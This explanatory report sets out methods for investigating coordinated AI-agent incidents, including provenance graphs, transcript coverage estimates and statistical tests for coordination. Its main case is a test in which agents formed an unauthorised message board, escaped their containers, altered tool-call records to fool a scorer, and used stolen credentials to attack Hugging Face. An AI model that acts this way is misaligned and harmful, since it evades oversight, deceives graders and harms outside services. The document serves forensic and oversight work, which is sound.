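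Errors of this size matter when somebody argues that one agent's message prompted another agent's action 30 seconds later, though not for the broad course of the attack. In one case the reconstruction placed an agent's tampering before the message board existed. Wijk and colleagues now think that the time was wrong, the transcript was out of order, or the action was not tampering.

Investigators can often establish the most useful kind of ordering without a clock. If a transcript shows a message at step 40 and the action at step 45, the agent received the message before it acted. Investigators need clocks to compare the timing of two runs, or of a run and a person's actions.

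The reconstruction depended on the board in one respect. For the early parts of some transcripts, Wijk and colleagues used the time at which the store had logged the agent's first post, so a later match between those transcripts and the board is partly a result of the method.

### How much is missing?

To find out how complete a collection of transcripts is, an investigator needs a separately made record of the same events. Wijk and colleagues used the message board. They drew messages from it at random and searched the transcripts for the run that had written each one. The share of messages they could trace is an estimate of how much of the board's activity the transcripts cover.

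They first did this with the roughly 285 transcripts they had in early August. Of 100 sampled messages, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they found the writer of only 3. OpenAI searched more closely for the writers of the same 15 messages and found those of 6. It then sampled 2,000 messages, kept about 300 that were very clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of them.

With samples this small it helps to calculate a range. Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval for a share *p* found in a sample of *n*, with *z* = 1.96:

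(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 3 of 15, *p* is 0.2 and the result is 0.26 ± 0.19, or 7% to 45%. The intervals in the table come from applying the formula to the published counts. The figure of 75 is 25% of 300.

| Transcripts searched | What the search found | Traced | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 285 | Writer of an attack message, first search | 3 of 15 (20%) | 7–45% |
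| About 285 | Writer of an attack message, closer search | 6 of 15 (40%) | 20–64% |
| About 285 | Writer of an attack message, OpenAI's larger sample | about 75 of 300 (25%) | 20–30% |
| About 1,300 | Exact action that wrote a message | 93 of 100 (93%) | 86–97% |
| About 1,300 | Exact action or likely writer | 99 of 100 (99%) | 94.6–99.8% |

The first two rows cover the same 15 messages, so sampling error does not explain the difference between them. The first search missed half of what was there to find. Wilson's interval does not account for such misses, so a traced share is best read as a minimum. OpenAI's 25% is probably a little low for the same reason. Still, all three checks indicate that the first set lacked most of the activity behind the attack.

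A set of transcripts from only a quarter of all runs cannot show that something never happened. If one run had received an order from a person, the set would miss that run three times out of four. If five runs had, the chance of missing all of them would still be about 24% (0.75⁵). At 90% coverage, that chance falls to 1 in 100,000. These figures assume that transcripts are missing at random, so they don't apply if someone withheld the incriminating ones.

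How OpenAI selected the transcripts therefore matters. It assembled the first set by searching for signs of particular steps in the intrusion. For the third visit, in mid-August, it supplied the transcripts it found by a simple search for traces of the board. Searching for traces of the board is much better for an investigation, because it includes runs whether or not anyone already suspected them, and an outsider can understand exactly what it leaves out.

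Wijk and colleagues repeated the test on 100 new messages, using the combined set of about 1,300 transcripts. They traced 93 messages to the exact action and 6 more to a likely writer, and could not place 1. (Their breakdown adds up to 101, which hardly affects the result.) They conclude that agents in the set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity. The sample alone gives slightly weaker support for that claim, since the interval starts just below 95%, but the way OpenAI selected the transcripts makes it believable.

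An agent's transcript may be incomplete. Three of the sampled messages appeared on the board 30 minutes, two hours and three and a half hours after the likely writer's transcript breaks off. Others came from parts of transcripts that a reset had wiped. Wijk and colleagues therefore estimate their coverage of the activity itself as lower, at a bit over 90%.

The test can miss quiet agents because it samples messages, and talkative agents write most of them. One percent of 63,000 messages is 630, which could be the entire output of 63 missing agents that posted ten messages each. An agent that only read the board would not appear in the test. The test also covers only one channel. OpenAI estimates that this part of the store held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication that went through the store, but agents also exchanged files on outside services.

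A second sample, drawn from the roughly 17,600 actions in Hugging Face's logs, would help with both problems. It would show how much of the attack the transcripts cover, including the part carried out by agents that rarely posted.

### Whether the records were altered

Complete records can still be false. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, with altered tool-call records that did not match what the machine did. All of these alterations were small tests by agents and easy to recognise. The agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, and the investigators saw no case of tampering meant to mislead people. They looked for larger or subtler alterations and found none, but they cannot rule them out. They also expect the true share to be somewhat above 7%, because their search missed a few cases they found in other ways.

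OpenAI maintains in its own report that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both reports came out on August 26. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's beforehand, but OpenAI had received their draft a week earlier, so it presumably knew about the 96 transcripts when it published that claim.

The two statements can both be true if they are about different logs. OpenAI may be right about graders simply because no grader in this test read the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues guess that if a grader had read transcripts, it would have seen ones like those they were given. The real disagreement is therefore probably about whether the monitors would have received the same false entries.

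An independent second record could settle this, provided it came from a system that the agents could not write to even after breaking out of their containers, as some did on July 9. An investigator could compare each altered entry in the 96 transcripts with the second record and with the log that the monitors read. If the monitors' log matched the second record, OpenAI's statement would hold, and the transcripts given to the outside investigators would be less reliable than the log. If the monitors' log contained the same false entries as the transcripts, the statement would be wrong.

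Comparing a random sample of unflagged tool calls would be even more useful, because investigators worry most about how many alterations went unnoticed. If all 300 calls in a sample matched, Wilson's formula would put the share of altered calls at no more than about 1.3%. Tamper-evident logging is no substitute, because it exposes later changes to a log but not entries that were already false when the system recorded them.

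Parts of such a comparison already exist. For the 93 messages that Wijk and colleagues traced to an exact action, the transcript records the posting and the store contains the message. Because these two records agree, the evidence that agents communicated is stronger than one might infer from the 7% figure. Hugging Face's logs could similarly confirm actions that reached its servers. The transcript may be the only surviving record of what an agent did solely inside its own container, so a finding that depends on one such entry needs more caution than one that depends on the board.

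## Tracing an action back to its instruction

Once the records are safe, an investigator can start from the harmful action and work backwards to whatever prompted it. This takes a few minutes when there are two agents and one note, as in the case of the missing file, but tracing an action through 1,200 agents and 63,000 messages requires a method and a way to record the result so that someone else can check it.

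### The provenance graph

A provenance graph maps how an action came about. Its nodes are people, agents, messages, tool calls and credentials. Its links record who or what wrote a message, read it, started a run or authorised an action. Command provenance is the recorded path through this graph by which an instruction reached the system that carried it out.

Much of the work on such graphs takes its vocabulary from *PROV-DM* (2013), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard. PROV has three basic classes: entities are pieces of data, such as a message; activities are processes, such as a tool call; and agents are the people, organisations or programs responsible for activities. An AI agent and the employee who launched it are both "agents" in PROV, so an investigator has to label which ones are people.

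| Link | PROV relation | In the case of the missing file |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote | *wasGeneratedBy* (message to process) and *wasAttributedTo* (message to agent) | The second agent wrote the note |
| Read | *used* | The first agent's run used the note |
| Started | *wasStartedBy* | The employee's task started the first agent's run |
| Authorised | *actedOnBehalfOf* | The first agent acted on behalf of the company |

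PROV links point backwards in time, from a tool call to the message it used and from that message to the process that produced it, so an investigator can search for an origin by following the arrows. Some published diagrams reverse the arrows for readability, so it helps to check their direction before using someone else's graph.

Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *PROV-AGENT*, extend the standard to AI agents by adding prompts, model calls, model responses and the tools that an agent runs. They use the example of a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where an agent chooses the settings for each layer and each choice feeds into the next. A bad decision could spread through the whole part, and an engineer can use the graph to trace it back to the prompt and sensor data behind it. Souza and colleagues demonstrate such queries but do not measure how often the answers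 are right. Accuracy may be hard to measure at present. *AgentTrails* (2026), which rebuilds similar graphs from ordinary chronological logs, acknowledges that no benchmark with known correct answers exists.

The "authorised" link needs the most care. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats recording provenance and reconstructing the chain of authority as the same operation, because *actedOnBehalfOf* links lead from a tool call through a worker agent and its coordinator to the humans in charge. This works where a designer set up the delegation. On OpenAI's message board, however, agents gave each other assignments with no authority from anyone. If an investigator recorded these as *actedOnBehalfOf*, the record would misrepresent requests as delegated authority, so it is safer to record each assignment as a message that one agent wrote and another read.

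Stolen credentials cause a similar problem. Hugging Face's servers accepted them, but the agents were not acting for the credentials' owners. In the graph, a stolen credential is something the tool call used.

### The backward search

The search itself has five steps.

1. Start at the harmful action. Find the tool call that did the damage and the run that made it.
2. List everything in the agent's context before that call. The context is the text the model had to work from: the system prompt, the task, messages, files, web pages, tool results and its own earlier reasoning.
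3. Label each input by source: a person, another agent, an outside document, the agent itself, or unknown.
4. Follow each message to the run that wrote it, find the step at which that run did so, and repeat steps 2 and 3 from there.
5. Stop a branch when it reaches a human input, an outside document or an agent that began without a request.

Somebody launched every run, so following "started" links would always lead back to a person. "Began without a request" therefore has to mean that nothing in the agent's context asked for that specific action or proposal. An investigator can only conclude this after seeing all of the agent's earlier context. If part of the transcript is missing, the investigator should mark the branch as broken. Otherwise, every gap in the records would look like an agent acting on its own initiative.

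The number of messages to examine also grows quickly with each step back. If every agent had read 20 messages, each by a different writer who had also read 20, there would be 8,000 messages to examine three steps back (20³), so investigators have to choose which branches to follow first. *When Does Execution Provenance Help Agent Memory Retrieval?* (2026) uses a strict rule for a related problem. It links an earlier output to a later tool call only if a web address, file path, file name, identifier or hash (a digital fingerprint of some data) appears in both and matches uniquely. Its graph also records which event came first, but the search ignores those links. Relying on unique matches seems a good rule for a first pass, since a rare string is unlikely to appear in two places by chance, while almost every event in a transcript comes before others it did not influence.

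### Five agents and one person

In this invented case, an operations manager called Dana runs five agents, A to E. Agent E cancels 200 customer orders that the company wanted to keep.

| Time | Who | What they did | What they had read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Dana | Starts all five agents and asks A to chase up unpaid orders | |
| 10:15 | A | Asks B for a list of orders unpaid for 30 days | Dana's request |
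| 10:40 | B | Puts a list of 200 orders in the shared folder | A's message |
| 11:30 | C | Leaves a note that stock is short and that cancelling unpaid orders would free some | Its task of checking stock; the stock records |
| 13:00 | D | Leaves a note that customers are complaining about slow deliveries | Its task of summarising complaints; customers' emails |
| 14:30 | E | Cancels the 200 orders, using Dana's account | Its task of keeping the order list up to date; B's list; C's note; D's note |

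The search starts at the 14:30 tool call. E's context contained its task from Dana, which is a human input, so that branch stops there. It also contained three items from other agents. B's list leads to A's message, which leads to Dana's request to chase up unpaid orders, another human input. D's note leads to the customers' emails, which are outside documents. C's note leads to C's transcript, which contains only stock records and a task to check them. Nobody had asked C what to do about the shortage, so this branch stops at C, which started it without a request.

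In this graph, Dana started every run, her request led to the list, and the cancellation went through on her account, but she never mentioned cancelling anything. The idea first appears in C's note. The investigator would therefore report that the proposal to cancel came from C, while Dana's instructions explain why the list existed and why E was working on orders. If she had asked A to "clear" the unpaid orders, this conclusion would be much less certain, because cancelling is one way to clear an order.

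Research on failures in multi-agent systems mostly addresses the narrower question of which step went wrong. *AgenTracer* (2025) looks for the decisive error, the earliest action whose correction would turn failure into success. If the orders would have survived without C's note, that note is the natural candidate. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines the failure step as the earliest point after which every feasible continuation fails. That would be E's cancellation, since E could still have left the orders alone until 14:30. Both definitions are reasonable, but they point to different agents, and neither is meant to identify who gave an instruction. *AgenTracer* also assumes that only one agent acts at a time, which is true of Dana's agents but not of the hundreds that were active at once on OpenAI's board.

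### Exposure, uptake and cause

A path through the graph shows that a message could have influenced an action. Whether it did depends on three claims, each stronger than the last.

Exposure means that the agent read the message. The evidence is a step in the transcript, before the action, where the text entered the agent's context. Showing that the message was on the board is not enough, and showing that the agent listed the board's contents may not be either. Agents posted messages as directory names, so listing the directories also listed the messages, and by the evening of July 9 the top-level list was 14 megabytes, according to one agent. That was far more text than an agent could use, and the harness may well have cut it short.

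Uptake means the agent's reasoning or action uses the message's content. To find it, the investigator looks for details from the message that reappear afterwards. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of this research, recommends tracing why an agent chose a tool, where the arguments (the values it passed to the tool) came from and how the result shaped later decisions. This is useful because one tool call may draw on several sources. E's cancellation took the order numbers from B's list and, apparently, the decision to cancel from C's note. If E's reasoning mentions the stock shortage but never the complaints, the evidence shows uptake of C's note but only exposure to D's.

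A message caused an action if the agent would not have acted as it did without the message. Investigators can rarely establish this from the transcript of a single run. E might have cancelled the orders anyway to keep the list up to date. The best evidence comes from comparing the run with similar runs in which the agent never received the message, or with a replay in which the investigator removes it.

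A transcript sometimes comes close to showing which message caused an agent's action. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent considered using an email account it had gained access to to ask the owner of a private dataset for permission to use the data. It asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering, and the first agent noted the veto and, as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, heeded it. After the veto, it reasoned that it should therefore not send the email, so the veto was a likely cause of its restraint. But it had already wondered whether the email was appropriate, so it might have dropped the idea without the veto.

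An agent can also be wrong about causes. The agent that started the main board posted its first message, and others replied. It then reasoned that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time. Wijk and colleagues think its message had inspired the other agents. An investigator who accepted the agent's reasoning would have recorded dozens of independent discoveries.

For their charts of what the agents were working on, Wijk and colleagues used a measure that falls between uptake and cause. An AI classifier selected up to ten important reads from each stretch of a transcript, counting a read only if the agent did something with the message. It scored each read from 1 to 5 by how much the agent changed what it was doing. Wijk and colleagues then squared the scores, so a 5 counts 25 times as much as a 1. This is a sensible way to find messages worth examining, and a high score is a reason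 to test for cause. It doesn't establish cause, because the classifier used only the transcript, which doesn't show what the agent would have done without the message.

### The first request and the handover

The agent that started the main board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its test task. It had judged the task impossible because the target program discarded the output that the specified bug affected. It had noticed other agents in the same package store and left them a message asking for ideas.

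That message traces back to the test task, what PHASEONE10841 had seen in the store, and its own reasoning. Some agents had been using a different board for about five hours, but PHASEONE10841 did not know about it. As far as Wijk and colleagues could determine, no message had asked the agent to contact anyone, so this branch ends at PHASEONE10841.

The graph still contains a human instruction. OpenAI gave the agents their tasks, with instructions to use only the specified bug and a warning that other approaches would fail. The task explains why the agent was looking for a way to pass, but it does not cover asking other agents for help. The graph also does not include the research model's training in working with other agents, which may partly explain why the agent thought of asking.

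About ten hours after the board began, a second agent introduced itself and asked for PHASEONE10841's notes. It had the same task and a much larger remaining budget. It also called itself PHASEONE, with a suffix that OpenAI redacted, and is referred to here as "the successor". PHASEONE10841 reasoned that the successor could take over the research and posted a file of its findings.

The records of this handover are unusually good. The successor read the file, which establishes exposure. It then reasoned that it did not need to check a certain piece of source code because its predecessor had confirmed that somebody had already inspected it, which is clear uptake. The file probably also caused the successor to skip the check, since the successor gave the file as its reason.

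Within hours the successor had published a way of breaking out of its container. The search can establish that it passed this method on, but not where the method came from. Wijk and colleagues do not know whether the successor worked it out itself, found it in the handover file or assembled it from other agents' results.

### How far the assignments reached

The successor sent hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the successor sent about 20% of all assignments on the board on July 9, about 5% by July 11, and roughly 10% over the periods when it was active, with other agents sending the rest. They warn that these figures are uncertain because they compare counts based on two different definitions of an assignment.

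To see how far the assignments travelled, Wijk and colleagues took 30 runs at random and found that 9 had at some point received an assignment downstream of the successor, meaning from the successor or from an agent further along one of its chains. Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval of 17% to 48%. The title of a figure in their web version refers to "30 randomly selected downstream agents". If this is the same sample, they may have drawn it only from runs already known to be downstream, though the wording of the main text suggests they drew it from all the runs.

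The count shows that the 9 runs received assignments, but not how many acted on them or how many would have done the same work anyway. Assignments do not seem to have been the main reason agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, AI analysis agents tagged only 25 as motivated by a direct assignment or a division of labour. The tags are rough and include assignments from any agent, but most of the 100 seem to have joined after reading what others had found, without an order.

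The attack also traces back to a different part of the graph, though one link is doubtful. At about 08:00 on July 9, PHASEONE10841 found a restricted Hugging Face dataset containing records from a similar test, and asked on the board whether anybody had Hugging Face credentials. Some agents began searching. Nearly 26 hours later, an agent called 38148c found working credentials and reasoned that it had to report at once to "MARB". Wijk and colleagues infer that an agent called MARB051 had probably given 38148c the assignment, but they had left OpenAI by the time they added this detail and could not check.

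The request and the discovery are both on record, but the connection between them is partly a guess. Such doubts compound along a chain. If an investigator were 80% sure of each of three links, and the doubts were independent, the whole chain would be only about 51% likely (0.8³). The successor does not appear in this chain. PHASEONE10841 seems to have made its request shortly before the handover, and Wijk and colleagues do not think the search for credentials was a major priority for the successor.

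### Why a coordinator is not proof of a commander

Someone who saw only the successor's messages might well suspect that a person was behind them. The successor divided up the work, chose agents for particular jobs and told some of them to recruit others. A human operator steering that one agent could have produced the same messages.

To determine whether a person told the successor to assign work, the investigator needs the incoming links, meaning everything in the successor's context before it began assigning tasks. The outgoing links show only where the assignments went. Wijk and colleagues describe the test task, the handover file and the board's messages, along with reasoning in which the successor decides to delegate because there are "too many duplicate efforts". They report no message from a person. The transcript may have failed to record human input, but the successor's role can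 be explained without it, because the successor had a large budget, a file of findings and a view of hundreds of other agents repeating the same work. It therefore had both the means and a reason to hand out tasks.

The successor also had no power to enforce its assignments. Agents on the board posted holds and vetoes to keep others from interfering with shared work. Agents often obeyed these, but one complained that many others were ignoring a hold. When the attack on Hugging Face grew, other agents took the lead. Wijk and colleagues' analysis agents identified eleven main coordinators of the attack, and the successor had a secondary role. It assigned agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face's servers and the programs used in the test. When they found none, it appeared to lose interest, but the others continued the attack.

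Investigators can also misread a coordinator's name. Wijk and colleagues at first took "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the board's projects. They learned it was an agent's name only on their third visit to OpenAI, when they had most of the transcripts. Anyone working from the messages alone could have made the same mistake, and might have concluded that the agents were following a plan with numbered phases that somebody had written in advance.

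### Where the chain breaks

An instruction's source is often lost in a summary. When a transcript grows too long for a model to take in at once, the harness may replace the older part with a summary. That summary might keep "look for Hugging Face credentials" but omit who asked for them, so the idea later looks like the agent's own. The investigator then has to go back to the original text, if the harness kept it. The source can also be lost in a handover file between two agents, as with the successor's way out of its container.

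A reused credential no longer reliably identifies who performed an action. One agent chose a stolen Hugging Face credential to request access to a dataset because the credential's account looked well established and so more likely to win approval. In Hugging Face's records, the request would appear to come from the account's owner. An investigator can still give the credential its own node and link it separately to the person who held it, the agent that found it and each run that used it. But these links show only who had access, and a run may have picked up a credential from the board without any instruction to use it.

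Unlogged channels are harder to deal with because the investigator may not know they exist. A graph built only from the main board would omit whatever the agents exchanged through outside services, and an agent that received its instructions through those services would appear to have started without a request.

Some actions are not prompted by a recent message. Wijk and colleagues traced one post to a background program that an agent had set up many hours earlier to write to the board whenever a common file-archiving tool ran. To trace a post like this, the investigator has to find the tool call that started the program and then what the agent had read before making that call. An agent can also act because nobody replied. One agent announced a plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object and went ahead when nobody did. The graph has no node for the absence of an objection, so the investigator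 has to record the deadline as part of the announcement.

After one agent accidentally posted as another on July 13, some agents began signing messages cryptographically, which lets a reader check that the same key signed two messages. By the end of that day, 19 agents had posted keys and signed 429 messages, less than 1% of the total. No independent evidence tied a key to a particular run, and at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Investigators therefore still need to find a signed message in a transcript.

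Paraphrase is probably the hardest break to repair. Suppose agent E had written "void the overdue ones to release inventory", which means the same as C's note but shares no file name, identifier or unusual phrase with it. The exact-match rule would find B's order numbers in E's tool call but miss C's note. The investigator would then have a well-supported path from the cancellation to Dana's request and none to C, even though C proposed the cancellation and Dana did not ask for it.

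Looser matching has the opposite fault of linking agents that had the same idea separately. On the evening of July 9, an agent on the board created a mailbox where others could leave it messages, and nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent created an inbox, reasoning that this was not the existing convention and that it might introduce one. Wijk and colleagues believe that it invented the idea independently. Another agent later inspected an existing inbox and copied the arrangement, saying so in its reasoning. A search for similar wording would link all of these agents, although only the last one clearly copied. To tell copying from independent invention, the investigator has to check what each agent had read.

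Several groups prefer to record the links as they form rather than reconstruct them afterwards. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes the Provenance-Centric Agentic System, which saves each step's dependencies as the step runs. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) proposes making text traceable as it is generated, so that an investigator could identify which agent produced it even without a full log. This would help when logs are lost or an agent uses a borrowed name. It would probably help less with paraphrase, since a reworded message would presumably carry the mark of the agent that reworded it.

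After an incident, investigators can usually only reconstruct the path from instruction to action, and long transcripts make the reconstruction less accurate. *DCFA* (2026), which uses language models to find the decisive error in a failed run, reports that accuracy falls sharply as the records become longer and more complex. Many transcripts in the Hugging Face case ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. If an AI tool proposes a path through records of that size, a person should treat it as a lead and read the original text at every link before relying on it.

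## Telling coordination from parallel behaviour

Without transcripts, investigators cannot trace messages between agents, so they have to work from what the systems did. Copies of one model with the same task may act alike without any contact, so similar or simultaneous actions do not prove that the agents communicated.

### Shared causes in the Hugging Face case

Tasks that no model had solved were 22% of the total but 93% of those discussed on the message board, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one ((0.93/198) ÷ (0.07/700)). Difficulty alone could explain this, though an outsider might suspect that somebody had sent the agents with the hardest tasks to the board. Wijk and colleagues explain that an agent with an impossible task searches widely for a way to cheat. Because the tasks concerned flaws in existing software, agents often thought of downloading other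 versions of it, which led them to the package store. Hundreds of agents could have reached the store separately in this way and met there.

Training was another shared cause. OpenAI found that some agents had learned during training to use improvised channels even when the official collaboration tool was switched off, and that training then reinforced the habit. Copies of the same model would have brought this habit to the test. So shared causes can explain why so many agents came to the board and were ready to use it. They don't explain how the agents then divided the work, which is recorded in messages.

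Similarity between agents can also make a real exchange hard to recognise. The message that started the main board was so terse that Wijk and colleagues thought other agents might struggle to understand it. But agents often seemed to understand such messages immediately, perhaps because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. If two copies need only a few words to coordinate, the amount of communication is a poor guide to how closely they did so.

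The mass stop on July 12 probably involved no agreement, though it could look like a planned retreat because all the main coordinators of the attack were gone by early that morning. Wijk and colleagues suspect an outside process, because the agents came from two batches with different start times and there was no visible discussion of a moment when many would run out of budget. They did not confirm this by examining the ends of the transcripts, which would be worth reading. An agent that had agreed to stop would probably have written that it was finishing, while a killed agent would break off in the middle of something.

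The size of a cluster is weak evidence of its cause, since a much smaller one on July 9 probably did result from an exchange between agents. Several agents had volunteered for an experiment in tampering with their own tool calls, and when they suddenly went quiet, another agent posted a warning on the board to stop the experiment. Seven agents had stopped in the five minutes before the warning, and no other five-minute interval in the surrounding 16 hours had more than four stops. Wijk and colleagues did not confirm that the experiment caused the seven stops, but if it did, those agents stopped because of a plan they had shared on the board.

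### How many coincidences to expect

Near-simultaneous posting can draw attention to a group of accounts, as with the comment farm on Moltbook, so it helps to know how often it happens by chance. Suppose two accounts each post 100 times at random moments in a day, which has 86,400 seconds. There are 100 × 100 = 10,000 ways to pair a post from one account with a post from the other. The two posts in a pair are within one second of each other if the second falls in a window two seconds wide, one second on either side of the first. The expected number of close pairs is therefore

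10,000 × 2/86,400 ≈ 0.23

If the coincidences are independent, the Poisson distribution gives a 21% chance of at least one close pair (1 − *e*^−0.23) and about a 0.17% chance of three or more. Three close pairs would be striking if the investigator already suspected these two accounts. But 1,000 such accounts form 499,500 pairs of accounts, and about 870 of those would have three or more close pairs by chance. Anyone who searches a whole platform for suspicious pairs of accounts therefore needs a far stricter threshold.

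The calculation also assumes that the accounts post evenly around the clock. If both are active only during the same eight hours, the expected number triples to 0.69.

A shared scheduler has a much larger effect. Suppose the software behind each account wakes its agent every 15 minutes, 96 times a day, and the agent posts within a second of waking. This produces about 96 close pairs, more than 400 times the number expected by chance. The excess rules out chance, but two strangers could produce it by installing the same software and leaving the timer on its default setting.

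Observers can also easily see a schedule where there isn't one. When containers reset in waves during the July test, one agent inferred a regular rhythm from the interval between two large waves and persuaded others to bring their plans forward. Wijk and colleagues report that no wave came at the time the agent had predicted. Two events are too few to establish a rhythm, and a good way to test for one is to predict when the next event will occur and check whether it does.

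### Shuffling the records

A shuffle test replaces the assumption of random posting with the accounts' own habits. The investigator counts the coincidences in the real data, then shifts or reorders one account's record and counts again, many times over. If *k* out of *N* shuffled versions have at least as many coincidences as the real data, then

*p* = (*k* + 1)/(*N* + 1)

With 200 shuffles, none of which matches the real count, *p* is about 0.005.

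The result depends on which habits the shuffle preserves. If the investigator scatters one account's posts at random across the day, the shuffled record loses the effect of a 15-minute timer, so coincidences caused by the timer look like coordination. Shifting the record by exactly 15 minutes leaves nearly all the coincidences in place, which shows that the timer is enough to explain them. Neither version can distinguish coordination from a hidden cause that has no regular rhythm. If an operator sends both accounts an order at irregular moments, scattering or shifting the posts breaks up the coincidences, just as it would if the accounts were replying to each other.

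Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, made two such comparisons on Moltbook. The first tested whether agents moved towards the kind of post that had earned them votes. For each run of ten posts, they measured whether the agent's next ten were closer in meaning to its best-scoring posts and further from its worst. Then they shuffled the scores among the posts and measured again. The real and shuffled results overlapped almost completely.

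Li and colleagues also tested whether an agent's posts became more similar to someone else's post after the agent commented on it. They compared the 20 posts the agent wrote before commenting with the 20 it wrote afterwards, then did the same for random posts from the same day that the agent had not commented on. The two sets of results again largely overlapped, and they attribute any remaining similarity to several agents writing about the same thing at the time, such as a news story.

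Choosing posts from the same day was sensible, because it controls for the day's news without the investigator having to know it. The finding is a useful warning that thousands of comments can pass between agents without much visible influence. But it is an average over a huge platform, so it could easily miss a few dozen accounts working closely together. The test also measures the topics of later posts, so it could miss two agents that coordinate a single action without changing what they usually write about.

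### Does one agent's past predict another's future?

Transfer entropy, which Thomas Schreiber introduced in *Measuring Information Transfer* (2000), measures whether A's past improves a prediction of B beyond what B's own past already provides. In its simplest form, which looks one step back, it is

*T*(A→B) = Σ *p*(*b*′, *b*, *a*) log₂ [*p*(*b*′ | *b*, *a*) / *p*(*b*′ | *b*)]

Here *b*′ is B's next action, *b* is B's previous action and *a* is A's previous action. The fraction is the probability of B's next action given both previous actions, divided by its probability given only B's. If knowing A's previous action never changes that probability, the fraction is always 1, so its logarithm and the transfer entropy are both 0.

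Transfer entropy improves on counting coincidences because it has a direction and accounts for B's habits, but it can still point to the wrong cause. Suppose a hidden scheduler tosses a coin every minute to decide whether to post. Account A follows the result at once and account B follows it a minute later. B's past actions don't help predict its next one, but A's last action predicts it perfectly. The transfer entropy from A to B is therefore one bit, the most possible for a yes-or-no action, even though B has never read anything from A.

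If the investigator finds the scheduler's log, the remedy is to add its last toss, *s*, to what is already known:

*T*(A→B | S) = Σ *p*(*b*′, *b*, *a*, *s*) log₂ [*p*(*b*′ | *b*, *a*, *s*) / *p*(*b*′ | *b*, *s*)]

In this example the result is zero, because A's action adds no information once the toss is known. But investigators can only include causes they have thought of.

Transfer entropy can also miss real influence. If A posts exactly every ten minutes and B answers each post, B's own past is enough to predict its next post, and the measure is close to zero. Transfer entropy also needs a lot of data. With yes-or-no actions and one step of history for each account, there are eight combinations to count, but with ten steps there are about two million (2²¹). Most of these will not occur during an incident lasting a few days, and small samples tend to make the estimate too high.

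### What two agents reveal only together

Partial information decomposition, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed in 2010, looks for a different sign of coordination. It splits the information that two agents' current actions provide about some later outcome, *Y*, into four parts:

*I*(A, B; *Y*) = *U*_A + *U*_B + *R* + *S*

*U*_A is the information that only A provides, and *U*_B is the information that only B provides. *R* is redundancy, the information that either would provide alone. *S* is synergy, the information available only from both together. Copies that merely act alike should produce a lot of redundancy, while a division of roles may show up as synergy.

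The data give only three quantities for these four unknowns: the joint information, the information from A alone (*U*_A + *R*) and the information from B alone (*U*_B + *R*). Researchers therefore have to add a definition of redundancy. They have proposed several, and the choice can change the result.

A common cause can also produce synergy. Suppose there are two possible topics, and a hidden controller tosses a coin every two minutes to decide whether two accounts will write on the same one or on different ones. It picks the particular topics afresh each minute. An observer who sees only one account's topic in the first minute learns nothing about whether the two will match in the second, but an observer who sees both topics knows whether they will. The information is exactly one bit, all of it synergy, even though neither account has read the other.

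### Riedl's guessing game

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied these ideas to groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. Each agent picked a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not exchange messages, see the other guesses or find out how many others there were. After each round, every agent learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

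Parallel behaviour fails at this game unless the target is divisible by ten. If all ten agents make the same guess, the total can change only in steps of ten, so the group swings between too high and too low. To hit any other target, some agents have to respond differently from the rest.

Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three conditions. One had plain instructions, another gave every agent an invented personality, and the last added an instruction to think about what the others might guess. One measure, the practical criterion, asks whether the group's error in one round, *V*ₜ, predicts its next error better than the individual guesses, *X*ₖ,ₜ, do when their separate contributions are added up:

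*I*(*V*ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁) − Σₖ *I*(*X*ₖ,ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁)

Another test uses the decomposition above to measure synergy between pairs of agents, with the pair's next two guesses as the outcome. Riedl compared the scores with those from shuffled data. Swapping guesses between agents within a round disrupts any stable roles, and reordering short blocks of rounds disrupts the timing.

On the practical criterion, only about 3.5% of groups scored significantly above their shuffled versions, less than the 5% expected by chance, yet the combined result for all the groups was highly significant. This can happen if many groups scored slightly high and few scored very high. The combined result is the one that matters for research on groups in general. But an investigator usually has one incident, which corresponds to one group, and this test would probably not give a significant result for it.

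The synergy measure picked out more individual groups, about 32%. The share was 20% with a different definition of redundancy and a different correction for small samples. The table shows how much the result also depends on the comparison. The *p*-values come from a version that sorts guesses into three levels instead of two.

| Condition | Groups with significant synergy | *p* after removing steady trends over time | *p* compared with agents that follow the feedback independently |
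|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instructions | 37% | 0.0004 | 0.999 |
| Personalities | 44% | 0.000003 | 0.896 |
| Personalities and thinking about others | 18% | 0.991 | 0.025 |

The last column is the most relevant to parallel behaviour because it compares the groups with agents Riedl simulated, which respond to "too high" and "too low" by a fixed rule and ignore one another. The apparent synergy in the first two conditions was no greater than such agents would produce. Only the groups told to think about others exceeded that level. This result is borderline, because a cautious significance threshold for three conditions would be about 0.017 (0.05/3). A stricter test of the early rounds gives it slightly more support.

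The prompt in that condition also told agents to consider what roles the others might be playing and to adjust their guesses to complement the group, so for the purposes of an investigation this coordination was instructed. The experiment shows that agents can adapt to one another through a shared signal alone, which means that an absence of messages does not rule out coordination. The experiment is weaker evidence that agents do this without being told to.

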